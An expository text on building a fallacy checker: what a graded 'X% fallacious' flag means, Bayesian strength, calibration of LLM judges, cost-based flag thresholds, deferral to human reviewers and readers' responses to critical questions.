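The answer to a critical question may be uncertain even when the question is the right one. A graded flag can show that uncertainty, but a label like "70% fallacious" can mean several things. A developer has to choose one meaning before anyone can test whether the number is right.

### What the number stands for

The number in a graded flag could be the probability that the argument is fallacious, how strongly the premises support the conclusion, or the share of competent judges who would call the argument fallacious.

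The probability that an argument is fallacious, the strength of its support and the share of judges who call it fallacious can differ. Take the comment "Lind says the ice will be gone by 2050, so it probably will be." If half the people whom commenters cite this way are experts, the probability that the argument is fallacious is about 50%. Its support is modest for a reader who doesn't know who Lind is. Eight out of ten judges might still call it fallacious because the comment gives no credentials. If someone then finds out that Lind has measured the ice for twenty years, the probability falls to nearly zero and the support becomes strong, but judges who read only the comment would still vote eight to two.

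### Strength as a likelihood ratio

The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, treat the classical fallacies as forms of argument that can be weak or strong depending on their content. They base their measure of strength on Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds on the conclusion before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. (Odds of 4 to 1 are the same as a probability of 80%.) The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. In the running pair, the evidence is that a particular person makes the forecast. The figures below are invented.

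| | Climatologist | Talk-show host |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of making the forecast if it is true | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of making the forecast if it is false | 20% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.25 |
| Probability of the forecast, starting from 50% | 80% | 56% |
| Probability of the forecast, starting from 10% | 31% | 12% |

The last row shows why an argument's strength is different from the probability of its conclusion. Someone who starts at 10% should still doubt the forecast after hearing the climatologist, although the argument is as strong as before. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a division of labour for courts in which the forensic expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury combines it with their own prior odds. The same division would suit a checker, because grading the final probability would mean fact-checking the forecast instead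 of assessing the argument.

Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the Bayesian approach has the advantage of being able to account for a source's reliability, which they say traditional approaches don't address. This is slightly unfair to Walton, whose critical questions do cover reliability, though they don't specify how much a doubtful source should weaken an argument.

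The same calculation works for the doctor who presumes that a medicine has no serious side effects because nobody has found any. Suppose trials detect a serious side effect 90% of the time when there is one, and report one by mistake 5% of the time when there isn't. A clean result has a 95% chance if the medicine is safe and a 10% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 9.5. If nobody has tested the medicine, there will be no findings whether it is safe or not, so the ratio is 1 and the argument gives no support. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) accordingly describes the textbook examples of this fallacy as weak inductive arguments rather than unsound ones.

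Hahn and Oaksford also tested whether people judge arguments in this way. They asked participants to rate arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes, and checked whether the ratings depended on the factors that a Bayesian account predicts. They conclude that such accounts can be extended to everyday argument.

The Bayesian approach needs probabilities that nobody knows. There is no record of how often climatologists make false forecasts about 2050, and even in forensic science people disagree about how to estimate a likelihood ratio. In another paper, Oaksford and Hahn defend the approach against critics, arguing that a theory of how strong arguments ought to seem is both desirable and possible. For a checker, the best defence is that comparing two arguments seldom takes exact figures. If the climatologist's chance of making a false forecast is anywhere from 10% to 40%,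 the likelihood ratio is between 8 and 2, still above the host's 1.25. That is enough to call the climatologist's argument stronger, but not to print "4" beside it. The theory also gives no ratio below which an argument becomes a fallacy, so a checker can't decide when to flag from a measure of strength alone.

### The share of judges

Reporting how judges divide avoids having to decide who is right. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a competition to detect 20 types of fallacy in Italian social media posts. Two experts labelled 1,440 posts about migration, climate change and public health. They met over five rounds to correct mistakes but kept the disagreements that came from reading a post differently. The organisers treat both experts' labels as equally valid, and they score each system against each expert's labels and average the two results.

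One post cites an "American study" to claim that a mutation spreads four times faster. Both experts marked an appeal to authority and vagueness. One also marked a hasty generalization and evading the burden of proof, while the other added only "doubt". No single list of labels can match both experts. On this post, a system that listed only the two shared labels would average 73 out of 100 on the F1 measure, while one that listed all five would average 82. Averaging can therefore reward a system for listing every label that any expert might choose, which is a problem for a checker that is supposed to avoid flagging sound arguments. A graded flag could instead show two labels as agreed and three as disputed.

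The best system in the competition scored 56.4. One team had a language model discuss each type of fallacy and then score how likely that type was to be present. When the team reported every type above a tuned threshold, its system found 68% of the experts' labels, but only 28% of the system's labels were correct. When the team instead used the scores to train a small model to predict each expert's labels, 53% of that model's labels were correct, but it found only 30.9% of the experts' labels.

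Two judges can only produce shares of zero, a half or one, so a figure such as 70% requires a larger panel. The judges on a panel can also share the same mistake, as with the eight who don't know who Lind is. And some of the FadeIT categories, such as loaded language and name-calling, concern wording more than reasoning, so readers can learn little from these scores about sound arguments in particular.

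### Calibration and how to measure it

To decide whether to flag an argument, a checker needs the probability that it is fallacious. That probability should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the arguments given a probability of 80% are fallacious.

A developer can check the stated probabilities with a reliability table, which groups arguments by probability and counts how many in each group are fallacious. This one describes an invented checker and 500 arguments.

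| Stated probability | Arguments | Fallacious | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 30% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 70% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The checker is reliable at the bottom of the scale and overconfident at the top. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the table as the average gap between the stated and actual figures, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.10. The result depends on how one draws the groups, so many researchers prefer the *Brier score*:

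Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that the argument is fallacious, and *y* is 1 if it is fallacious and 0 if it is not. A lower score is better. If the climatologist's argument is sound, a grade of 35% adds a penalty of 0.12, while a flat verdict of "fallacious", treated as 100%, adds a penalty of 1. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Brier score rewards honesty, since a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence.

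A perfectly calibrated checker can still be useless. In the table, 150 of the 500 arguments are fallacious, so a checker that gave every argument 30% would have a calibration error of zero, but it would always give the climatologist and the host the same grade. This weakness shows up in the Brier score, where that checker gets 0.21, slightly worse than the overconfident checker's 0.19.

A grade can also be wrong because it shows the wrong number. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) note in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that a model's confidence in its answer is different from the probability of the "yes" class. A model that answers "not fallacious" with 95% confidence is giving the argument a 5% chance of being fallacious. If a program displays the 95% as the grade, it marks the argument as very likely fallacious when the model judged the opposite.

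### How well models state their confidence

In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to choose the better of two answers, one correct and one subtly wrong, and to state their confidence. Most were overconfident. GPT-4o was right about half the time and had a calibration error of 0.39. Qwen3-235B, a much more accurate open-weight model, had the lowest calibration error, at 0.12.

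Newer judges do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), which also tests choices between two answers, reports calibration errors of 0.056 for Anthropic's Haiku, 0.075 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.087 for Anthropic's Opus. Jev 1.14, a model designed for fast decisions, had the lowest error, 0.019. The two studies used different tests, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

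A fallacy checker grades one text by itself, which is also harder to check than a choice between two answers. When the general-purpose models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* rated single answers for helpfulness, their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.43 to 0.44 with people's ratings. The best fast decision model reached 0.50. Noise in the human ratings probably explains part of the gap, but not all of it.

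Results from question answering suggest that calibration also depends on difficulty. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, but five did worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

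The direct evidence on fallacies comes from a model that is long out of date. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) found that GPT-3.5-turbo was overconfident when naming fallacies. It was better calibrated, but still somewhat overconfident, when the prompt included questions about the text's goal, its reasoning and possible counterarguments. The study does not show how a current model would grade scheme-matched arguments. Such arguments are hard cases, so the pattern Michael and colleagues found gives some reason to expect overconfidence.

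### Where to set the threshold

A checker with a calibrated probability still has to decide when to show a flag. The answer depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an argument is fallacious, *W* the cost of wrongly flagging a sound argument and *M* the cost of missing a fallacy. Flagging the argument has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, because it is a mistake only if the argument is sound. Staying silent has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, which means when

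*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong flag is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75.

In the earlier example of 1,000 arguments, the best system in the Touché competition would wrongly flag 152 sound arguments and miss 22 fallacies. At three penalty points per wrong flag and one per miss, its total would be 478, compared with 100 for showing no flags. With those penalties, the system would be worth installing only if it could grade its flags and show just the surest ones.

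The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. The invented checker in the reliability table gave 100 arguments a probability of 0.90, well above the threshold of 0.75, but only 60 of them were fallacious. Because of this overconfidence, following the rule produces 40 wrong flags and a penalty of 120 points, twice the 60-point penalty for flagging none of them.

The weight given to each error is a matter of judgment and depends on the output. A critical question does less damage to a sound argument than the word "fallacious" does, so it can have a lower threshold. If a needless question is half as bad as a missed fallacy, the checker should ask whenever the probability of a fallacy is above one third. It could then ask a question from 33% to 75% and show a stronger flag above 75%. In the middle range, it could instead withhold judgment and send the case to a reviewer, which the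 next section covers.

### Grades that bunch together

Thresholds are of little use if nearly every argument gets the same grade. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. For each model, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct.

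A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. Dai and Wang measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how good the model was at the task. A score of 1 is the benchmark for good separation. With the 0 to 20 scale, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. This change is easy for a developer to try. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst.

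The same pattern appears when models score texts. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), about 30% of the confidence figures were exactly 0.80, and selecting high-confidence scores did not isolate the cases where the models agreed. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) is an extreme case. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

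Bunching also limits a developer's choice of threshold. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three yes-or-no tasks and found that a single stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which to accept or withhold an answer. If a checker only outputs 70%, 80% or 95%, thresholds of 81% and 94% have the same effect.

### Calibration on new material

A checker can be well calibrated on the arguments its developer tested and badly calibrated elsewhere, partly because the base rate of fallacies can differ. Suppose half of the test arguments were fallacious and the checker correctly gave one group of them an 80% chance of being fallacious. With even prior odds, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. On a comment thread where only 10% of arguments are fallacious, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so arguments with the same signs have a 31% chance of being fallacious, but the checker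 will still output 80% unless somebody corrects it.

This correction assumes that only the mix of sound and fallacious arguments has changed, not what each kind looks like. Real changes of material usually alter both. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested AI judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code, and adjusted their stated probabilities in several ways. A correction that assumed only the mix had changed made the probabilities worse in 49% of cases. A standard two-parameter correction, fitted on one task and applied to another, made them worse in 34%. A one-parameter correction, fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new task, made them worse in only 9%.

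Those figures come from small open models, but a stronger judge had the same problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, corrections carried over from another task raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while a correction fitted on 16 examples from the new task lowered it by 0.052. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new material without labels from that material or some assumption about it. Before using a checker on a new forum, a developer should have people label a sample of arguments from that forum. Sixteen would be a bare minimum, especially where fallacies are rare, since a sample that small might contain only one or two.

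### Confidence in the wrong thing

A high grade may only mean that the checker is sure which scheme an argument uses, which was the weakness of Singh and colleagues' classifier. The classifier also missed real fallacies. When it misclassified a fallacy from its own benchmark, it chose "none" 77% of the time and seldom confused one fallacy with another. Singh and colleagues recorded labels, not probabilities, so their results don't show whether grades would have the same fault. They probably would if the classifier's probabilities rest on the same cues as its labels.

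A developer can guard against this by asking for two probabilities: that the argument uses a given scheme and, if it does, that it misuses the scheme. The chance of that fallacy is the product of the two. For the climatologist, a good checker might give 0.95 and 0.05, or about 5%. For the host, it might give 0.95 and 0.90, or about 86%. A checker that reports 95% for both arguments is probably reporting only its confidence that the scheme is present.

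A model can also be confident when it is wrong. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that language models tended to be more confident about the types of fallacy they rated as more logical, such as appeals to nature and to tradition. A checker with this tendency would be most confident when it mistook a fallacy for sound reasoning.

### Why grading does not sharpen a checker's judgment

Suppose a checker gives the climatologist's argument 90% and the host's 85%. Recalibration lowers the grades to 40% and 35%, but the sound argument still looks worse than the fallacy, and any threshold that flags the host's argument also flags the climatologist's.

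This holds for any recalibration that keeps grades in the same order. Researchers measure the ordering with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fallacious argument gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing adjustment leaves AUROC unchanged. Such an adjustment can make the stated probabilities accurate but cannot improve how well the checker tells sound arguments from fallacious ones.

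A grade lets readers choose which errors they would rather risk. In the reliability table, a checker that flags everything graded 70% or higher wrongly flags 65 sound arguments. Raising the threshold to 90% reduces that to 40 but misses another 25 fallacies. A verdict is the same grade with the threshold already chosen, usually by someone who has not considered the harm a wrong flag can do. Readers who see the number can choose the threshold themselves, and a later section looks at how they interpret it.

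A checker needs better judgment or more information, such as the answer to a critical question, to improve the ordering. Even then, the extra answers can make the ordering worse. Sun and colleagues had models answer ten sub-questions about each case and trained a simple formula to combine the answers. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, this raised a small Llama model's score from 0.80 to 0.91 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.95 to 0.67 on biomedical questions. A developer who adds critical questions to a strong checker should therefore compare its ranking before and after.

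## Deferring to a human reviewer

When a checker has low confidence in its verdict on an argument, it can send the argument to a human reviewer instead of returning a question. The comment that cites only "Lind" is a good candidate for review, because a reviewer can find out who Lind is. This protects a sound argument only if the checker sends it to the reviewer and the reviewer judges it correctly.

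### Deciding only the confident cases

In *selective prediction*, a program answers only when its confidence is high enough. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and developers plot the error rate on those cases against coverage.

The hypothetical checker in the earlier reliability table gave each of 500 arguments a probability of being fallacious. Suppose it labels an argument fallacious when that probability is above 50%, and its confidence is the probability that its label is correct. Probabilities of 10% and 90% then both count as 90% confidence.

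| Arguments the checker decides | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with 90% confidence | 60% | 60 of 300 | 20% |
| Those with at least 70% confidence | 90% | 110 of 450 | 24% |
| All of them | 100% | 130 of 500 | 26% |

Sending the 50 least confident cases to a reviewer who is always right removes 20 errors, or 40 per hundred reviews. The next 150 reviews remove 50 errors, or 33 per hundred. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that such diminishing returns follow from a result Chow published in 1970.

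Even at 60% coverage, 40 of the 60 remaining errors are wrong flags on sound arguments that the checker graded at 90%. A curve of total errors does not show this, so a developer who wants to protect sound arguments should plot wrong flags separately.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow's rule is to defer when the best automatic decision has a higher expected cost than a review. As before, silence costs *pM* on average and a flag costs (1 − *p*)*W*, where *p* is the probability of a fallacy and *M* and *W* are the costs of a miss and a wrong flag. Let *c* be the cost of a review, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. Silence and a flag both cost more than *c* when

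*c* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *c* / *W*

If the penalty is 3 for a wrong flag, 1 for a miss and 0.4 for a review, the checker stays silent when the probability of a fallacy is below 0.40, defers to a reviewer from 0.40 to about 0.87, and flags above that. The table applies these thresholds to probabilities from earlier examples.

| Argument | *p* | Cost of silence | Cost of a flag | Cost of a review | Cheapest action |
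|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climatologist | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 0.40 | Stay silent |
| Lind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 | Defer |
| Talk-show host | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Defer |

Without a reviewer, the checker would start flagging at 0.75, where staying silent and flagging each carry a loss of 0.75. A review reduces the loss most at that point, so it is never worthwhile if the review itself adds a loss of more than 0.75.

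*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the simpler version in which both mistakes cost 1, so the band runs from *c* to 1 − *c*. If a review costs 0.2, the checker makes the same decision whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate mainly near the edges of the band. The cost of review can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, checking who Lind is takes less time than checking a disputed statistical method.

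*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are far off. For example, if the invented checker applied the rule to its stated probabilities, it would stay silent on 300 arguments and miss 45 fallacies (a loss of 45), send 100 arguments for review (a loss of 40), and flag 100 arguments, 40 of them wrongly (a loss of 120). The total loss would be 205, compared with 150 if it never flagged anything or sent anything for review. With the true probabilities, the same rule would give a loss of 125.

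### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer can instead set the threshold from labelled examples, without relying on the stated probabilities. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. The developer picks a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure has four steps:

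1. Collect human judgments on a few hundred examples. The main tests used 500.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the examples that pass.
3. Calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
4. Lower the threshold gradually, and stop before that upper limit exceeds the target.

If 100 examples pass a threshold, for instance, the model may disagree with people on at most five of them. Ten disagreements would match the 90% target exactly, but a model whose true agreement rate is below 90% could easily get that result by luck.

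The procedure decides more cases if the confidence scores are good. Jung and colleagues improve the scores by simulating a panel of annotators. They show the model a few judgments by one human annotator before it answers, repeat this with other annotators' judgments, and average the results. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. On one benchmark this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. To save money, they have a cheap model judge first and use a stronger model only when the cheap model's confidence is too low.

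| Material and target | Method | Cases decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, with the threshold set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers, 85% | GPT-4, with the threshold set equal to the target | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chat answers, 85% | *Trust or Escalate* | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model. A better model would just decide more cases. The method escalates cases only to stronger models and leaves the rest undecided, so a fallacy checker built this way would still need people to decide those.

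The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled examples. It still held when Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, but that is a mild change. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a related method, warns that new material or a reworded prompt may weaken such guarantees.

A more serious problem for sound arguments is that the guarantee covers only the average over all decided cases. If 5% of those cases are scheme-matched arguments like the climatologist's, a checker could flag them all and still reach 90% agreement. A developer should therefore set a separate target for scheme-matched arguments, using labelled examples of them. Agreement also means agreement with the people who supplied the labels, so if they flag appeals to experts out of distrust, the checker will flag them too.

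Some doubtful cases need a search more than a reviewer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tested models that judge whether an answer to a factual question is correct. An unsure model searches the web and judges again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. With a permitted error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of cases one model decided from 7% to 82% on one set of questions. With a 5% limit, no model decided more than 21% of cases in any test. Searching also made the models less certain in 14–29% of cases. A checker could use the same sequence for Lind, whose field of work may be easy to look up, and call on a reviewer only if the search fails.

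### When the reviewer is wrong

So far the reviewer has always been right. Suppose instead that the reviewer misjudges a share *e* of sound arguments and the same share of fallacies. A review then costs *c* + *e*(1 − *p*)*W* + *epM*, because the developer pays for the reviewer's mistakes as well as their time. With the same costs as before, the band shrinks quickly:

| Reviewer's error rate | The checker defers when *p* is between |
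|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 and 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.50 and 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.58 and 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.71 and 0.77 |
| Above 23% | Never |

People who label fallacies often disagree, so error rates this high are plausible. For *CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024), two experts with doctorates in linguistics labeled 237 comments from the dataset. Their agreement averaged 0.47 across the eight fallacies and "none", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.28 on whether a comment was fallacious at all. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.53 out of 5 on average.

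That agreement score gives a rough estimate of the experts' error rate. If half the comments are fallacious and each expert errs independently at rate *e*, the expected score is (1 − 2*e*)². A score of 0.28 then implies that each expert is wrong about 24% of the time, slightly too often for deferral to be worthwhile. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be wrong 14% of the time, but three reviews would cost 1.2, and review can save at most 0.75. These assumptions are crude. Some comments have no clear right answer, and two experts can make the same mistake, which the agreement score would not reveal.

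Discussion doesn't remove the disagreement. *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) describes FAINA, a dataset of Italian social media posts labelled by two experts. After five rounds of discussion, their agreement was still only 0.62 on which passages were fallacious and 0.54 on which fallacies they contained. The work took about 380 person-hours for 1,440 posts, or about 16 minutes per post. The experts had to choose among 20 fallacies and mark exact passages, so a reviewer who only answers yes or no for a simple checker should be faster.

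Crowdworkers are cheaper but less consistent. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) gave short fallacious arguments to groups of three crowdworkers. Agreement on the type of fallacy ranged from 0.014, barely above chance, to 0.591. The workers found a fallacy in about 87% of the arguments, and in fewer when a language model had added emotional wording. None of the arguments was sound, so the study does not show how often crowdworkers fault good reasoning.

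The three people who checked Singh and colleagues' scheme-matched arguments did better. Each also judged eight real fallacies mixed in as a test, and they caught seven, seven and six. Their agreement on whether an argument was valid was 0.69, though Yeh and colleagues used a different measure. Seeing each argument's scheme and critical question may have helped them, but nobody has compared reviewers with and without that information.

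Reviewers are also likely to be less reliable on deferred cases than on average ones. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments per case and found that an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the models decided, but only 82% on cases the models left undecided. A developer should therefore measure reviewers' errors on deferred arguments, for example by mixing in some whose answers are known.

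### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who first sees "Fallacious: appeal to authority" may look for reasons to agree. This is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it from aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis. People act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. This evidence comes from other fields, so the size of the effect among reviewers of fallacy flags is unknown.

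Even a moderate bias would matter. Suppose a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time when working alone accepts the checker's flag without thinking in one case out of five. They would then fault 28% of the sound arguments sent with a flag and miss 8% of the fallacies instead of 10%. With the same costs, the band would shrink from 0.58–0.82 to 0.70–0.79.

The simplest precaution is to hide the checker's grade until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. The reviewer still needs anything a search found about Lind and the full comment thread, because Lind's job may be mentioned three comments earlier. A neutral critical question, such as "What is Lind's experience with sea ice?", shows the reviewer what to check without suggesting an answer. The reviewer should also be able to answer "can't tell" instead of guessing.

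If the queue contains only arguments that the checker flagged, reviewers will soon learn this and may start to expect a fallacy, even when the grade is hidden. Mixing in unflagged arguments makes the queue less suggestive but gives reviewers more work.

### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for each review sends a case to the reviewer when the checker is unsure, even if the reviewer would do no better. *Learning to defer* addresses this by training the deferral rule on the reviewer's decisions as well as the right answers. Suppose the checker correctly judges 60% of appeals to experts and 60% of slippery slopes, while the reviewer correctly judges 90% of the appeals to experts and 60% of the slippery slopes. Then only the appeals to experts are worth sending. The rule could even defer cases where the checker is confident, if reviewers have often overturned the checker's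 flags on similar arguments.

The training data are hard to get because they need both correct answers and reviewers' judgments on the same examples. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis leaves out changes in reviewers' behaviour and limits on their availability. It also warns that errors may fall unevenly on different groups, and that it can be unclear who is accountable when a person and a model share a decision. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that newer methods cover reviewers who were not in the training data. For a small forum with two or three volunteers, a simple band is probably more realistic.

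### While the argument waits

Human review does not scale well. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts each. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds and review the posts that fall between them. Lykouris and Weng argue that this is inefficient because the numbers of posts and reviewers keep changing. Their alternative sends a post for review only if the expected harm of deciding without a person exceeds the delay it would add for other posts.

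*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that, for language models, the best policy defers less as the backlog grows. In the running example with a perfect reviewer, if the queue raises the cost of another review from 0.4 to 0.6, the band narrows from 0.40–0.87 to 0.60–0.80. Lind's comment, at 0.50, then goes unmarked, which does its author no harm. But arguments between 0.80 and 0.87 get automatic flags, and between 13% and 20% of those arguments are sound. When the queue is full, it would be kinder to show a critical question on them instead.

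The checker also has to display something while an argument waits for review. If a comment gets 80% of its readers on the first day and the review takes two days, most readers see only the temporary display. A flag on a sound argument can therefore do most of its harm before the reviewer removes it.

With the losses assumed here, leaving a waiting argument unmarked has a lower expected loss than a temporary flag up to a probability of 0.75. Above that, the flag has the lower expected loss. A developer who defers mainly to protect authors should leave arguments above 0.75 unmarked too, even though the host's argument, at 0.86, would then stand for two days without a warning. A public "under review" notice is a mild flag, so it is better to notify only the author, who may then explain who Lind is and settle the matter before the reviewer gets to it.

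### Confident mistakes that no reviewer sees

Deferral doesn't help when the checker gives a sound argument a high probability of being fallacious. The hypothetical checker rated 100 arguments as 90% likely to be fallacious, which is above the range it sends to a reviewer, so it flags all of them without review, including the 40 that are sound.

Real models make confident mistakes too. Saketos and colleagues had two small language models answer each medical exam question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a system that accepts a cheap judge's confident decisions and passes the others to a stronger model. On prose that, like arguments in a comment thread, has no reference answer, every language model judge in the study was close to chance but still confident.

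These mistakes are also hard to discover, because the checker gets feedback only on the cases it defers. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that overestimates its accuracy early on may stop deferring a type of case and so never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their method assumes low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. It also assumes that reviewers are always right, which is doubtful for fallacies.

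A simpler remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions. If 40% of confident flags are wrong, a sample of ten has a better than 99% chance of including at least one mistake. If only 5% are wrong, reviewers need a sample of 59 for a 95% chance. Sampling each argumentation scheme separately is best, because a checker can be reliable on one and poor on another. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the 21 qualities rated. The paper also proposes a way to work out how many human ratings to collect alongside the model's.

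Authors can appeal against a flag, which sends it directly to a reviewer even if the system was confident in it. Appeals only work for authors who see the flag and have time to contest it. If the person who cited the climatologist left the forum years ago, a wrong flag on their comment will probably stay unless it turns up in a random sample.

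## What readers do with questions, hedges and grades

Most flags reach readers without human review, so the harm from a wrong flag depends on what readers do with it. A critical question beside the climatologist's argument may lead readers to find the answer or just make them trust the argument less.

A single accuracy figure can hide this loss of trust in sound arguments. Suppose that, without help, readers reject 60 of 100 faulty arguments and 20 of 100 sound ones. The table compares two invented tools.

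| | Faulty arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | Correct judgments, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| Tool that improves judgment | 75 | 20 | 155 |
| Tool that makes readers suspicious | 75 | 35 | 140 |

An experiment that used only faulty arguments could give the same score to a tool that helps readers spot faulty arguments and a tool that makes them doubt all arguments. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026) cites misinformation research by Hoes and colleagues in which several interventions reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible.

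### Questions compared with explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a test of critical questions. In it, 204 people judged whether short arguments on contested topics were logically valid. They received either no feedback, an AI verdict with an explanation, or a question that pointed to the same information. People recognised flawed arguments most accurately when given questions. They also wanted more information before making up their minds, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*.

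One of the questions appears in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers. The example argument is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one British bill means that other government actions would fail too. The question is in effect an objection, because it identifies the weak step and has only one plausible answer.

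The Business Digest article *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for another item, the argument that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing a game. Half of the participants accepted this argument when the AI presented it as a statement, while 70% spotted the faulty generalization when the AI asked about it. A single item is weak evidence about the average across items, and because this one was a fallacy, it doesn't show how questions affect readers' judgments of sound arguments.

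The effect on sound arguments is much less clear. MIT Media Lab describes the gain as better accuracy on logically invalid statements, which both invented tools in the table would produce. The AI in the experiment was also always right, so participants never saw a question that wrongly suggested a flaw in a valid argument, as happens when a checker flags the climatologist.

Applying the method to everyday arguments raises a further difficulty. A question modelled on the one about the Equality Bill would be "If one climatologist expects the ice to be gone by 2050, does it follow that it will be?" Strictly speaking, it doesn't, because the climatologist could be wrong, but a reader who answers correctly could then reject a sound argument. "Is the person cited an expert on sea ice?" is safer, because the correct answer supports the argument.

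A more recent trial, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), compared different kinds of question for people reviewing plans and drafts that an AI had written for a writing project. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's output. Participants got questions about the plan's assumptions, what-if questions, both or neither. The researchers then scored each participant on whether they correctly identified if errors were present.

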